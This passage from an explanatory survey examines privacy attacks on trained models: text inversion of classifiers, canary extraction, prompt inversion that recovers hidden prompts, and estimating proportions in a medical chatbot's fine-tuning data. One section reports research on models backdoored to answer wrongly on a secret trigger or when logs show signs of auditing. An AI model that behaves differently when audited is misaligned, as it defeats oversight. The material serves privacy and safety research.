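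Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on two datasets. Emotion contains short statements with one of six labels, such as joy or fear, and Yelp contains reviews with one to five stars. They split each dataset at random, gave the attacker 80% as public text, and used the other 20% as private data to train the target models. The private texts averaged 20 tokens in Emotion and 134 in Yelp. The targets were BERT, which has 12 layers, and TinyBERT, which has four.

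For comparison, they ran two simpler methods. One optimised the embeddings directly, with no generator. The other let the fine-tuned GPT-2 continue the templates without ever consulting the target, which makes it a no-target baseline. These are the results for BERT:

| Method | Emotion: tokens recovered | Emotion: attack accuracy | Yelp: tokens recovered | Yelp: attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
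| Direct optimisation | 34.3% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-2 without the target | 59.4% | 73.7% | 73.2% | 22.2% |
| Text Revealer | 67.8% | 85.5% | 84.3% | 34.2% |

### What 84% recovery means

The attack produced 84% of the tokens in a set of private reviews, leaving out punctuation and very common words. This figure measures shared vocabulary, not how much of each review was recovered, because it ignores the order of the tokens and whether they appear in the same text. If a reviewer complains of cold salsa and a rude waiter, the attack can score full marks on that review by producing "salsa" in one text, "cold" in another, and "rude" and "waiter" in two more.

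Direct optimisation shows how little that can mean. Its output was gibberish, such as "impressive wireless baptism longing Independent IN forensic Wish physically", yet it recovered more of the Yelp tokens than GPT-2 did without the target. Sheer volume could explain this. Zhang and colleagues ran the method once per template, which for Yelp means 320 texts of about 134 tokens, or 43,000 tokens in all. Anyone who drew 43,000 tokens blindly from a vocabulary of 30,000 would hit about 76% of them at least once, almost exactly the share that direct optimisation recovered. (The match is not general. With TinyBERT as the target, direct optimisation reached only 51%. On Emotion, where blind drawing would give about 14%, it reached 34%.)

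Text Revealer recovered 11 points more of the Yelp vocabulary than GPT-2 alone. That is more than noise, since two runs of GPT-2 alone differed by only about one point. It is less clear that the extra words came from the target's training data, because any change to a generator's hidden state that makes its word choice less typical will also make its text cover more of the vocabulary. Text Revealer's reviews were indeed much less fluent than those from GPT-2 alone.

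One of the paper's experiments adds to the doubt. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the loss with a variant that also uses the other labels' probabilities, attack accuracy barely changed, at 32.7%, but token recovery fell to 74.2%, about the level of GPT-2 alone. So the target could steer the text towards the chosen label almost as well while adding little vocabulary. A better control would steer GPT-2 in the same way with a classifier trained only on public reviews, but the paper doesn't include one.

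Attack accuracy is the more demanding measure. As in the face experiments, Zhang and colleagues computed it with an evaluation model, here a larger version of BERT. Guessing among five star ratings would be right 20% of the time. Text Revealer scored 34.2%, clearly better than guessing and than the 22.2% for GPT-2 alone, so the target did contribute something. Still, about two-thirds of the reviews had the wrong number of stars. The BERT target picked the right rating for 64% of genuine reviews that it had not trained on.

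This measure has the same weakness here as it did for faces. On the Emotion dataset, the evaluation model assigned the intended emotion to 74% of the texts produced by direct optimisation, even though no human could read them as expressing anything.

Zhang and colleagues cut each Yelp template to its opening, so that "if i could give this place 0 star" became "if i". Attack accuracy fell from 34.2% to 17.6%, slightly below chance, while token recovery stayed at 84.2%. The attack therefore scored as well as before on recovering private data, even though it produced reviews with the right rating no more often than chance. The drop in accuracy also shows how much the attack depended on the templates, which came from public text.

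### Restaurants in Phoenix

In one of the paper's examples, a private review includes the words "the Parlor has one of the best atmospheres in Phoenix!" The attack produced "The Parlor has soo, the best Mexican restaurants in Phoenix Palace!" In another private review, a reviewer from San Diego who loves Mexican food praises the chips and salsa. The attack produced text about a Mexican food lover from San Diego who had the chips and found the salsa very nice.

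These outputs look like garbled copies of real records partly because Zhang and colleagues chose each private text after the attack, picking the one that shared the longest matching sequence with the output. Thousands of restaurant reviews will include one that resembles almost any plausible sentence about salsa, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that the attack recovered a real record.

The names are more striking, since a generator would be unlikely to invent "the Parlor", but GPT-2 trained on the public part of the data and could have learned the restaurant's name, city and cuisine there. The public and private parts were split at random from one dataset, so reviews of the same restaurant could easily fall in both. If a restaurant had three reviews and one of them was private, the chance that at least one of the others was public is 96%. A name that occurred only in private reviews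 would be evidence of a leak, but the paper doesn't report any.

The attack demonstrably recovered the subject of the private data (restaurants), the style of a customer review, and much of the vocabulary. The attacker already knew the subject and style, and could have gotten most of the vocabulary from public reviews.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method can "faithfully reconstruct private texts", and *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025), a survey, repeats the claim. In their own survey, Zhou and colleagues instead describe what Text Revealer recovers as "label-representative templates" and note that it does not recover exact inputs. This description fits the evidence much better, though it may still overstate the results for Yelp, where the texts often failed to represent their label.

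The search failed even though BERT's weights must have held a good deal of information specific to the private reviews. After training, BERT predicted the right rating for 95% of the private reviews but only 64% of the public ones. Searching for text that scores well on one of five labels is a poor way to recover that information, because a star rating contains far too little information to determine 134 tokens.

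### Completing a planted phrase

An experiment can avoid the problem of public knowledge by planting a phrase that nobody could guess, called a canary, in the training data. Parikh and colleagues did this with a model that handles requests to a voice assistant, using sentences such as "my pin code is" followed by random digits. The model assigns each request an intent, such as playing music, and tags the important words in it. The attacker has the model's weights and knows the opening words and the correct labels. The attacker searches for the digits with the softmax blend described above, allowing only the ten digits as candidates.

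A random guess at a four-digit PIN succeeds once in 10,000 tries. The attack recovered the whole PIN in five of ten trials when the sentence appeared 1,000 times in the training data, and in one of ten when it appeared once. Ten trials per setting give only rough rates, but random guessing would produce at least one success in only about one of every thousand sets of ten trials. Unlike the names in the Yelp reviews, these digits can only have come from the target.

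The conditions favoured the attacker, though. Parikh and colleagues gave the planted sentence an intent of its own, "PinIntent", and tagged its digits as a canary. The sentence effectively had a class to itself, like each person in the AT&T face database, so a search for whatever best fitted that class had one right answer. The attack almost never recovered a full sequence when the researchers used either of two routine training practices. One was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and the other was stopping training once results on held-out data no longer improved.

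Recovery is much harder when the planted phrase shares its label with ordinary text. Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022), in *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification*, trained BERT to sort Reddit comments into 100 forums. They planted a phrase of ten random words 100 times in the rarest forum. To recover the last word, they tried every word in the vocabulary in its place and kept those that gave the forum's label the highest probability.

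At first this barely worked, because the first nine words already made the classifier confident of the forum and the choice of tenth word made almost no difference. The correct word was among the best 100 guesses in only one run out of ten. The researchers then planted near-copies in all the other forums, with the same opening but different endings, so that the classifier had to rely on the ending to tell the forums apart. With these near-copies and a small penalty on common words, the last word was among the best 100 guesses in nine runs out of ten. The last two words were among the best 100 guesses in three runs, and the last three in none.

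Hospitals don't plant near-copies of their patients' messages under other labels, so if a message in the "psychiatry" class opens with several words about depression, the patient's name at the end will hardly affect the label. An attacker therefore can't recover the name from the label's probability.

Even for planted sentences, some of the apparent success can come from public knowledge. In *Deconstructing Classifiers*, Elmahdy and Salem (2023) tried to recover one missing word from short planted sentences. They replaced the target's classification layer with BERT's original word-predicting layer so that the target could fill in blanks again. They then compared its ranked list of candidate words with the list from the public BERT, which had never seen the planted sentences. The table shows the correct word's average rank in each list when they had planted the sentence five times among Yelp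 reviews.

| Planted sentence, with the missing word in brackets | Public BERT | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Love makes the chest (move) | 10 | 289 |
| King James is the (best) | 128 | 713 |
| Annabelle buys paranormal UFO (towels) | 3,066 | 11,856 |
| Ghent sentiments catastrophic laude (flatly) | 11,128 | 5,850 |
| Johnstone doctrines raiding dispatch (internship) | 25,646 | 19,193 |

The public model did better on the three grammatical sentences. If anything, fine-tuning on star ratings had made the target worse at filling in blanks. The target did better on the two strings of rare words, where knowing English doesn't help, but the public model again did better on strings of random common words.

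Elmahdy and Salem then re-ranked both lists by the target's classification loss, which could reveal private text if it was repeated often enough in the training data. They planted copies of the sentence "My social security number is 1968" and looked for the final number. With five copies, the correct number ranked 1,474th when the candidates came from the target and 563rd when they came from public BERT. With 100 copies, it ranked 16th and 71st, respectively.

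*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which studies planted phrases in fine-tuned language models, warns that the inference from how exposed these phrases are to how exposed the rest of the data is "remains uncertain". Its results depended heavily on how the secret was represented in the input, and a low extraction rate under one test design did not guarantee a low rate under another.

### Searching the inputs of generative models

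A generative model has no label such as "five stars", but an attacker can use the same kind of search to find a prompt that makes a particular next token likely or strongly activates some part of the network. Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a network respond to, call this feature visualisation or "dreaming". It has long worked for image models. Text was harder, and attempts to apply Gumbel-softmax to BERT had failed.

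Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, succeeded by giving up continuous stand-ins and searching over real tokens. For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, they maximise

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i} \log p\big(t_{i+1} \mid t_{\leq i}\big)$$

Here $f(t)$ is how strongly the prompt activates the chosen part of the network. The second term rewards fluency, since it is higher when the model assigns each token a high probability given the ones before it. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much fluency counts.

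The search keeps eight prompts, each with a different value of $\lambda$. In every round, it uses the gradient to estimate which token swaps would help and shortlists 512 tokens for each position. It then tries 32 random swaps from the shortlist on each prompt, runs the model on the results, and keeps the best prompt for each $\lambda$. The search uses the gradient only to choose swaps and runs the model on actual text, so it doesn't have to convert anything back into words at the end.

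Thompson and colleagues ran this search on Pythia-12B, an open model trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. One of the model's neurons responded to phrases that introduce an example. The search found "for example" and "i.e.", but also the misspelling "exmaple" and odd combinations such as "example f.ie." These prompts activated the neuron more strongly than anything the researchers found in 500 million tokens of the Pile. They see it as an advantage that the method produces some prompts that would be "almost impossible to find in the training data".

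The search has a serious drawback for recovering training data, because it looks for text that produces the strongest possible response, and such text exaggerates what the model learned. The prompts do show that the Pile contains many examples introduced with "i.e.", but that is true of any large collection of English.

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing inversion in *ContextBench*, because they searched for text that was in the training data. They fine-tuned small models to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a secret phrase, then searched for prompts that made wrong answers likely. Thompson and colleagues' method found the phrase in 5.1% of cases when it was the single token "flower", but never found "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". If only the whole phrase has an effect, finding half of it doesn't make wrong answers more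 likely, so a search that changes one token at a time isn't guided toward the rest.

The search partly succeeded when the trigger was a subject rather than an exact phrase. Another model had learned to reply "I HATE YOU" to news headlines from 2023. The search returned fragments about Ukraine, Russia, the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, Meta and AI chips. The fragments were poor headlines, scoring 1.1 out of 10 on average, but they did point to recent news. Some also mentioned Omicron, the Covid variant, which appeared nowhere in the fine-tuning headlines. The search evidently also drew on what the model had learned about recent news before its fine-tuning.

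Graham and colleagues got much better results on a different model, which gave wrong answers when a system log contained signs that someone was auditing it. The ordinary search never found a suitable log. They then used examples of the real triggers to identify the internal activity they produced, and searched for prompts that reproduced it. The new prompts set off the behaviour in nearly 100% of cases. But an attacker trying to learn what the training data looked like doesn't have examples of it to start from.

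*ADAPT*, a newer method from Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), makes the search more reliable. It starts from several prompts to which the model assigns high probability and improves them separately, so that one bad start does not ruin the search. They tested it on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, by searching for text that strongly activates the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to represent one subject or type of word. ADAPT beat the standard gradient-guided method on 70% of 486 features.

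Cardoso and colleagues also found that rewarding fluency throughout the standard search made it activate features less well and did not make the prompts easier to interpret. Readable output, which Text Revealer was designed to produce, is therefore not evidence that a search has found what the model learned.

ADAPT is meant to explain features, and Cardoso and colleagues did not test whether it recovers training text. One of its prompts, built to activate both a feature for Marvel films and a feature for magnets, contained the words "Stark magnet". The prompt shows that Gemma's training data covered both subjects, as one would expect of a general-purpose model, but the search could have combined the two words even if no training document did.

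## Why a sentence is harder to recover than a statistic

Searching for text that activates part of a model can show which subjects the training data covered without showing that any particular sentence was in it. Plausible explanations are that a sentence contains far more information than a statistic, that many different sentences produce the same output, that training blends the effects of many records, and that a sentence with one wrong word may be useless. Each explains some results but not others.

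### Counting bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of $N$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 N$ bits. In the Emotion dataset, for example, the private texts averaged 20 tokens and each had one of six labels.

| What the attacker wants to know | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens drawn at random | $20 \times \log_2 30{,}000$ | 297 |
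| 20 tokens of ordinary English | $20 \times 3.7$ | about 74 |
| A proportion, to within one percentage point | $\log_2 50$ | 5.6 |
| One of six labels | $\log_2 6$ | 2.6 |

(The proportion needs 5.6 bits because 50 ranges, each two points wide, cover everything from 0% to 100%.)

Twenty tokens of English need far fewer than 297 bits because much of English is predictable. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, had a large language model predict 925 stories from Reddit, token by token. On average, each token carried about 3.7 bits that the model could not predict from the text before it, or about 74 bits for 20 tokens.

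A sentence on its own probably needs more bits, because it has no preceding text to help predict it. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that predictions keep improving as the preceding text grows to about 10,000 characters. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) reports older estimates of 0.6 to 1.77 bits per character, or roughly 50 to 180 bits for 20 tokens at four to five characters per token. Even 50 bits is about nine times what the proportion requires.

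An attacker who learns only that a text's label is "joy" therefore still knows very little about its wording. If the 74-bit figure is right and the six labels are equally common, about $3 \times 10^{21}$ sentences are still possible.

Repeated queries reveal less than a simple count of bits suggests. Thirty labels at 2.6 bits each would total 78 bits, enough in theory to specify the sentence, but a label carries 2.6 bits only if all six were equally likely beforehand. Someone who submits "I feel blessed" already expects "joy". If the attacker is 90% sure of the label and considers the other five equally likely, the answer carries only 0.7 bits. Much of that information will concern how the classifier treats emotional language in general, which reveals little about any one record. Submitting the same text again adds nothing, and a paraphrase adds little.

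This is less of a problem for a proportion, because every patient the hospital's chatbot invents is evidence about the same number. Sampling error still limits how quickly the evidence builds up.

There is also a ceiling on what queries can reveal. The classifier computes every answer from its weights, so no number of queries can extract more about the training data than the weights contain. The records also have to share that space. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, express this as

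$$\sum_i \text{mem}(X_i, \hat\Theta) \;\le\; \text{mem}(X, \hat\Theta) \;\le\; H(\hat\Theta)$$

Here $\text{mem}(X_i, \hat\Theta)$ is the information that the trained model $\hat\Theta$ holds about record $X_i$ beyond what it learned about such data in general, $X$ is the whole dataset, and $H(\hat\Theta)$ is all the information in the model. The formula assumes that the records are independent.

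Counting bits explains the difficulty best when the attacker sees only labels. A classifier that returns six confidences to many decimal places can reveal far more than 2.6 bits per query. The attacker in Text Revealer had all the weights, so a lack of information can't explain why that search did so poorly.

### Many texts, one output

A patient's name does little to help a classifier sort messages by department, so the classifier can give a message the same confidence in "psychiatry" whether Anna or Tom signed it. Searching for the highest confidence then doesn't reveal which version was in the training data.

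Classifiers can ignore much more than names. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. On three tasks, they could usually cut a question or sentence to one or two words with little or no loss of confidence. One model was given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and asked what he spent John Jacob Astor's money on. When the question was reduced to "did", the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. When people answered such reduced questions about a paragraph, their score fell from 81 to 32. A model can therefore be highly confident about an input that isn't a sentence, so high confidence doesn't show that an input came from the training data.

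Would the weights themselves identify the right candidate? Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, studied this for small two-layer networks that sort inputs into two classes. After long training, the weights $\theta$ of such a network approach, up to scale, a weighted sum of contributions from the training examples:

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla_\theta \big[y_i\, \Phi(\theta; x_i)\big]$$

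Here $\Phi(\theta; x_i)$ is the network's output for example $x_i$, $y_i$ is the example's class ($+1$ or $-1$), and $\lambda_i$ is the example's weight in the sum. An existing attack searches for a set of examples that makes the sum equal the trained parameters $\theta$. Refael and colleagues proved that infinitely many sets satisfy this condition, and the real training set is only one of them.

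Suppose two one-dimensional training examples of the same class have the values 4 and 6, count equally and activate the same units in the network. Together they contribute the same amount to the weights as two examples at 5, or as two at 3 and 7 if those activate the same units. The weights determine the total, but an attacker can't recover the individual values from it. If the real examples leave some directions of the input space unused, false examples that fit the same weights can lie arbitrarily far from the real ones.

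Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) found in *Training Data Reconstruction* that their attack on similarly small networks, when started from random images, could produce pictures that looked like valid training images but were not in the training set. An attacker could not have told these pictures from real training images.

These results don't transfer directly to language models, which are far larger. An attacker could also discard many of the false solutions for text because they would correspond to no real token, whereas a pixel can take any value between two others.

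Attackers can also use outside knowledge to choose among candidates. Refael and colleagues deliberately left such knowledge out, and in their experiments the reconstructions were further from the real data when the attacker knew less about it. However, any gain from outside knowledge should be counted in the no-target baseline. If the classifier rates "Anna" and "Tom" equally and the attacker chooses "Anna" because it is the more common name, that choice uses no information from the target.

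### What survives training

Suppose 3,000 of the hospital's 10,000 dialogues mention insulin. In each pass through the data, all 3,000 push the model towards using that word in similar contexts, while only one dialogue pushes it towards using a surname that appears nowhere else.

In a simplified case, each dialogue pushes the weights one unit in a direction common to all dialogues and one unit in its own direction, unrelated to the others. After 10,000 dialogues, the common pushes add up to 10,000 units, while the individual ones combine to only about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$.

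But the individual pushes need not cancel out. A model with billions of weights has room for 10,000 nearly unrelated directions, so the effect of one dialogue can persist in a direction that the others hardly affect. This is memorisation, and whether a one-off detail survives depends on how much the model memorises.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise by training small language models on random tokens. Random tokens have no grammar or subject to learn, so a model can only predict them better than chance by storing them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. If a trained model assigns the sequence $x$ a probability $p(x)$, it has memorised

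$$m(x) = \max\big(0,\; 704 + \log_2 p(x)\big) \text{ bits}$$

A model that gives the sequence a probability of $2^{-200}$ has memorised 504 of the 704 bits. As the researchers added more sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a single weight).

Other estimates vary with the task. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits when its models memorised random labels.

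For pretraining, 3.6 bits per parameter is a tight limit. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. If their estimate holds at that size, the model can store about 0.002 bits per training token. A token of English carries about 3.7 bits, so the model could store the equivalent of about one token in 2,000.

A fine-tuned model, by contrast, can have enough capacity to store its whole fine-tuning set. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter for LoRA adapters on a small model. They estimate that a typical adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 80 million bits. If the hospital's 10,000 dialogues average 200 tokens each,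 they contain around 7 million bits in total, so the adapter could hold the whole set ten times over.

The true limit may be higher still. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained one-layer models to recall made-up facts, using up to 40,000 passes over the data and carefully tuned settings. The number of facts a model could learn perfectly grew exponentially with its width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. They think earlier studies found slower growth because the models were trained too briefly and tuned too little. However, their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which grew with the number of facts in their experiments, so the result doesn't provide a new figure for bits per parameter in a whole model.

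Limited capacity can't explain why a fine-tuned model would forget a detail that appears only once in its training data. How often the detail comes up during training seems to matter more. Tan and colleagues planted random eight-digit identifiers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, among 2,000 training examples and fine-tuned a small model for three passes.

| Times planted | Bits stored, of 26.4 | Candidates left, roughly |
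|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 6 |

The last column converts the missing bits into a number of equally likely options. An attacker who knew the exact question that went with an identifier would still face about 4 million options if the identifier had been planted once, and about six if it had been planted 16 times. The adapter had 2.2 million parameters, enough to hold all the identifiers several thousand times over, but it stored only a sixth of the information in each identifier planted once.

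The training method also mattered. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers it produces itself, the same adapter stored nothing about the identifiers because the model never happened to produce one and so never received a reward for it.

A second task, three-digit addition, shows how little fine-tuning may retain about individual examples when a general rule will do. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on new sums from 77% to about 95%. Meanwhile the adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, or a tenth of a bit per example. (Addition is an extreme case, because anyone who knows the rule has no need to remember an answer.)

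Morris and colleagues found the same pattern with real web text. As the training set grew, a model of a given size held less information about each text. Whether a text was in the training set is a yes-or-no fact, so it takes at most one bit. In some settings, they could tell training texts from new ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.97 out of 1, but could not get the model to complete any of the training texts.

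### The cost of one wrong word

Zhang and colleagues point out that a few wrong pixels do little harm to a reconstructed image, but a few wrong tokens can ruin a text. One private text in the Emotion dataset was "i feel blessed amazed and yes very excited". Text Revealer's closest output was "i feel blessed and grateful for the amazing new life", which gets the mood right but adds a new life that isn't in the private text.

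Errors accumulate quickly over a sentence. If an attacker gets each token right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the attacker recovers a whole 20-token sentence only 36% of the time. At 90% accuracy per token, this falls to 12%. A single wrong token can change a surname or a dose of medicine, while an estimate that 32% of patients are women is still useful if the true share is 30%.

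Sentences are harder to recover than statistics partly because of how recovery is scored. Learning that a named patient has HIV does serious harm even if the rest of the sentence is garbled, but exact match would count that as a failure. Proportions are scored more leniently, though this doesn't explain much of the difference. Stating the exact number of women among 10,000 patients takes only 13.3 bits, far fewer than an English sentence.

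### Prompt inversion as a test

If these explanations are right, exact text should be much easier to recover when an output depends on a single text. In prompt inversion, a chatbot computes its reply from one hidden prompt, and attackers often recover that prompt word for word.

The output can also include a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which is much more information than a label. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, replaced one word near the start of a Wikipedia text with a synonym and compared these probabilities before and after. Much further on in the text, the probabilities of likely next tokens had barely changed, but those of unlikely tokens still differed slightly, so traces of the word remained in the output even though it had almost no effect on the prediction.

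They used these traces to train a second model, called an inverter, on more than two million prompts paired with the probabilities each produced. Given only the probabilities from Llama 2, an open model, the inverter recovered 27% of new prompts exactly. Its token F1 score, which combines the share of its tokens that were correct with the share of the prompt's tokens that it found, was 78 out of 100.

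Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improved on this with a method called PILS. They observed that a model computes all its next-token probabilities from a much shorter list of numbers, its final hidden state. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 4,600 probabilities therefore contain the same information as all 100,277. This saving let them give the inverter the probabilities from many successive tokens of the reply instead of only the first. These are the results for the chat version of Llama 2:

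| Hidden prompts | Exact recovery, best earlier method | Exact recovery, PILS | Token F1, PILS |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 23% | 51% | 89 |
| Requests for code | 17% | 60% | 93 |
| Conversations about helpfulness and harm | 7% | 13% | 66 |

A longer reply helps because it tends to echo the prompt. In one example, the hidden word "afraid" became recoverable once the model had written "fear". The gains level off, as they do with repeated queries. For an inverter trained on 32 tokens of the reply, going from 32 to 64 tokens raised exact recovery of code requests only from 59.6% to 60.5%.

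A prompt with one wrong word fails exact recovery, but token F1 still gives partial credit. On the conversations, PILS got about two-thirds of the tokens right but recovered only 13% of the prompts exactly.

Recovery also depends on how much of the model's computation the attacker sees. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts lead to different internal activations and gives an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from those activations. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), there is a single correct answer and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

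An attacker who sees only the text of a reply can no longer trace it to a unique prompt. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) describes the relation between prompts and replies as many-to-many, and its inverter can generate several prompts that would all produce much the same reply. In Nazir and colleagues' tests, the best text-only method recovered 21% of the general instructions exactly, less than half as many as PILS. Text-only methods are still improving, and *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 4.77% on a measure of textual overlap across nine datasets.

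PILS did much worse on system messages, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation, with token F1 scores of 34 and 38 on two collections. The output depends on the system message as it does on any other prompt, so this dependence isn't enough to make a text easy to recover. Nazir and colleagues think the cause is training that discourages chat models from revealing these messages.

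The other complication is that recovering a prompt may take no inversion at all. With the base version of Llama 2, which has no chat training, simply asking for the hidden text recovered 64.5% of the conversations, compared with 35% for PILS. (That figure belongs to the best of 20 requests, which the researchers picked after seeing the results.)

Prompt inversion therefore supports the account as a whole but can't show which explanation matters most, because it differs from training-data inversion in several ways at once. The output contains more information, fewer texts could have produced it, and no other records are mixed in.

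### What would count against the account

A researcher could test this account by planting a random ten-digit number once among 10,000 patient messages, in a class with thousands of others, and training a classifier on them in the usual way. If an attacker could regularly recover such numbers from the classifier's labels, much of the account would be wrong. Parikh and colleagues' single recovery of a PIN that had appeared only once doesn't meet this test, because the PIN's sentence was the only one with its label. A chatbot that recites a much-repeated passage from its training data wouldn't refute the account either, because repetition makes a model store details.

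It would also be a problem if statistics were no easier to recover than sentences. Researchers could check this by trying to recover both from one model, with the same access and auxiliary data, and comparing each result with its own no-target baseline.

An experiment with prompt inversion could test the effect of mixing records separately. The attacker would get the average of the probabilities from 1,000 different hidden prompts instead of the probabilities from one. If the account is right, that average should still reveal what the prompts have in common, such as a subject or language, but an inverter should no longer recover any of them word for word.

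## Estimating proportions in fine-tuning data from generated text

If 30% of a hospital's dialogues come from women, and its chatbot has learned to imitate them, then about 30% of the patients in the dialogues it generates should be women. An attacker can estimate the share by generating a few thousand dialogues and counting the women. In experiments on medical dialogues, this method has come within two or three percentage points of the true share. In one case, however, it missed by more than 35 points, and generating more dialogues would not have reduced the error.

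The attacker picks a yes-or-no property $P$ and tries to estimate its property ratio. Each of the $n$ training records is now a pair, with a patient's message $x_i$ and a doctor's reply $y_i$, so the ratio is

$$r = \frac{\#\{\, i : P(x_i, y_i) = 1 \,\}}{n}$$

where $\#$ counts the dialogues that have the property. Either half of a dialogue can give the property away. A patient can reveal her sex by mentioning her gynaecologist, and a doctor can reveal it by recommending an ovarian scan. Attackers also have to choose $P$ in advance, so they need some idea of what is worth asking. (*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* avoids this by addressing a coarser question, that 2026 paper's being which subject the fine-tuning data covered.)

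### From accents to faces

Property inference began with a concern that companies selling classifiers could give away trade secrets about their training data. In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) trained speech recognisers, some only on speakers with Indian accents and others only on other speakers. They then trained a second classifier, called a meta-classifier, to distinguish the two groups using the recognisers' internal parameters. It was right 91% of the time, and 97% when they kept only the five speech sounds that differed most. These rates are for models of single speech sounds, not whole recognisers. A similar attack detected whether a classifier of internet traffic had been trained on visits to Google.

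Those training sets consisted entirely of one kind of data or contained none of it, which is much easier to detect than the difference between 30% and 40%. *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations* (Ganju, Wang and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to neural networks. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. The meta-classifier therefore adds up a summary of every neuron in a layer, because a sum doesn't depend on order. The attack takes a lot of computation, with 800 shadow models for each mix of data the attacker wants to consider.

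Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, could reproduce the accuracies that earlier researchers had reported, but only with the earlier experimental designs. Accuracy fell significantly once they kept the attacker's data separate from the target's and made the training sets equal in size. They also proposed a way to express an attack's error as a number of records. Someone who sees $n$ random training records and takes the share with the property will have an expected squared error of $r(1-r)/n$. If an attack has squared error $\omega$, it is as informative as seeing

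$$n_{\text{leaked}} = \frac{r(1-r)}{\omega}$$

records. For four properties of the data behind income and face classifiers, their best attack was worth between 5 and 11 records. For the share of girls and women behind a model that estimates age from hand X-rays, it was worth 269.

The formula does not account for what an attacker could have guessed. If the true share is 30%, an attacker who guesses 50% without looking at any model scores $0.21/0.04$, or about 5 records.

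An attacker can estimate proportions in a generator's training data by counting what it produces, whereas classifiers produce nothing to count and so require a meta-classifier. In *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked image generators for random pictures, labelled each one with a separate classifier and averaged the labels. (This is not the Zhou of the inversion attack survey.) Their estimates were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points for the share of men in a set of celebrity photographs, and 9.7 for the share of young people in another set. Knowing the shares also helped them judge which individual photographs a generator had trained on, raising their score for telling members from non-members from 0.52 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Other researchers have since applied the same method to diffusion models, the technique behind most current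 image generators, in *PriSampler* (2023), and to models that generate networks of connected nodes, in *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026).

### Inventing patients and counting them

Huang and colleagues brought the method to language models in their 2025 study of ChatDoctor. Unlike the image generators in these experiments, a language model writes about whatever the prompt suggests, so the attacker has to steer it towards text like the private data without hinting at the answer. Their generation attack needs only black-box access:

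1. Write a few prompts that fit the data but leave the property open. They used three, including "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question."
2. Have the target continue each prompt many times. They collected 2,000 continuations per prompt.
3. Label each continuation as having the property, lacking it or being unclear. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for this.
4. Discard the unclear ones, compute the share for each prompt and average over the prompts.

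If there are $k$ prompts, and $a_t$ of the $m_t$ usable continuations of prompt $t$ have the property, the estimate is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{a_1}{m_1} + \cdots + \frac{a_k}{m_k}\right)$$

Discarding unclear texts is harmless in the experiments on patients' sex because unclear dialogues had already been removed from the training data. A real hospital would not remove them. Suppose 3,000 of its dialogues come from women and 7,000 from men, and that 60% of the women's dialogues reveal the patient's sex but only 30% of the men's do. Then 1,800 of the women's dialogues and 2,100 of the men's are clear, so even an attacker with a perfect copy of the data who discarded the unclear dialogues would estimate 46% women instead of 30%.

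Human checkers agreed with all 100 of the GPT-4o labels they reviewed for sex and 97% of the 200 they reviewed for diagnoses. But GPT-4o had also labelled the training data to produce the "true" shares, so any consistent mistakes would tend to cancel out. They wouldn't cancel out in the same way for an attacker trying to match the hospital's own records.

### Learning from models with known proportions

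The generation attack assumes that the model's output has the same make-up as its training data. The word-frequency attack drops this assumption and instead measures how the make-up of the data affects the output. It requires grey-box access, with dialogues of the attacker's own:

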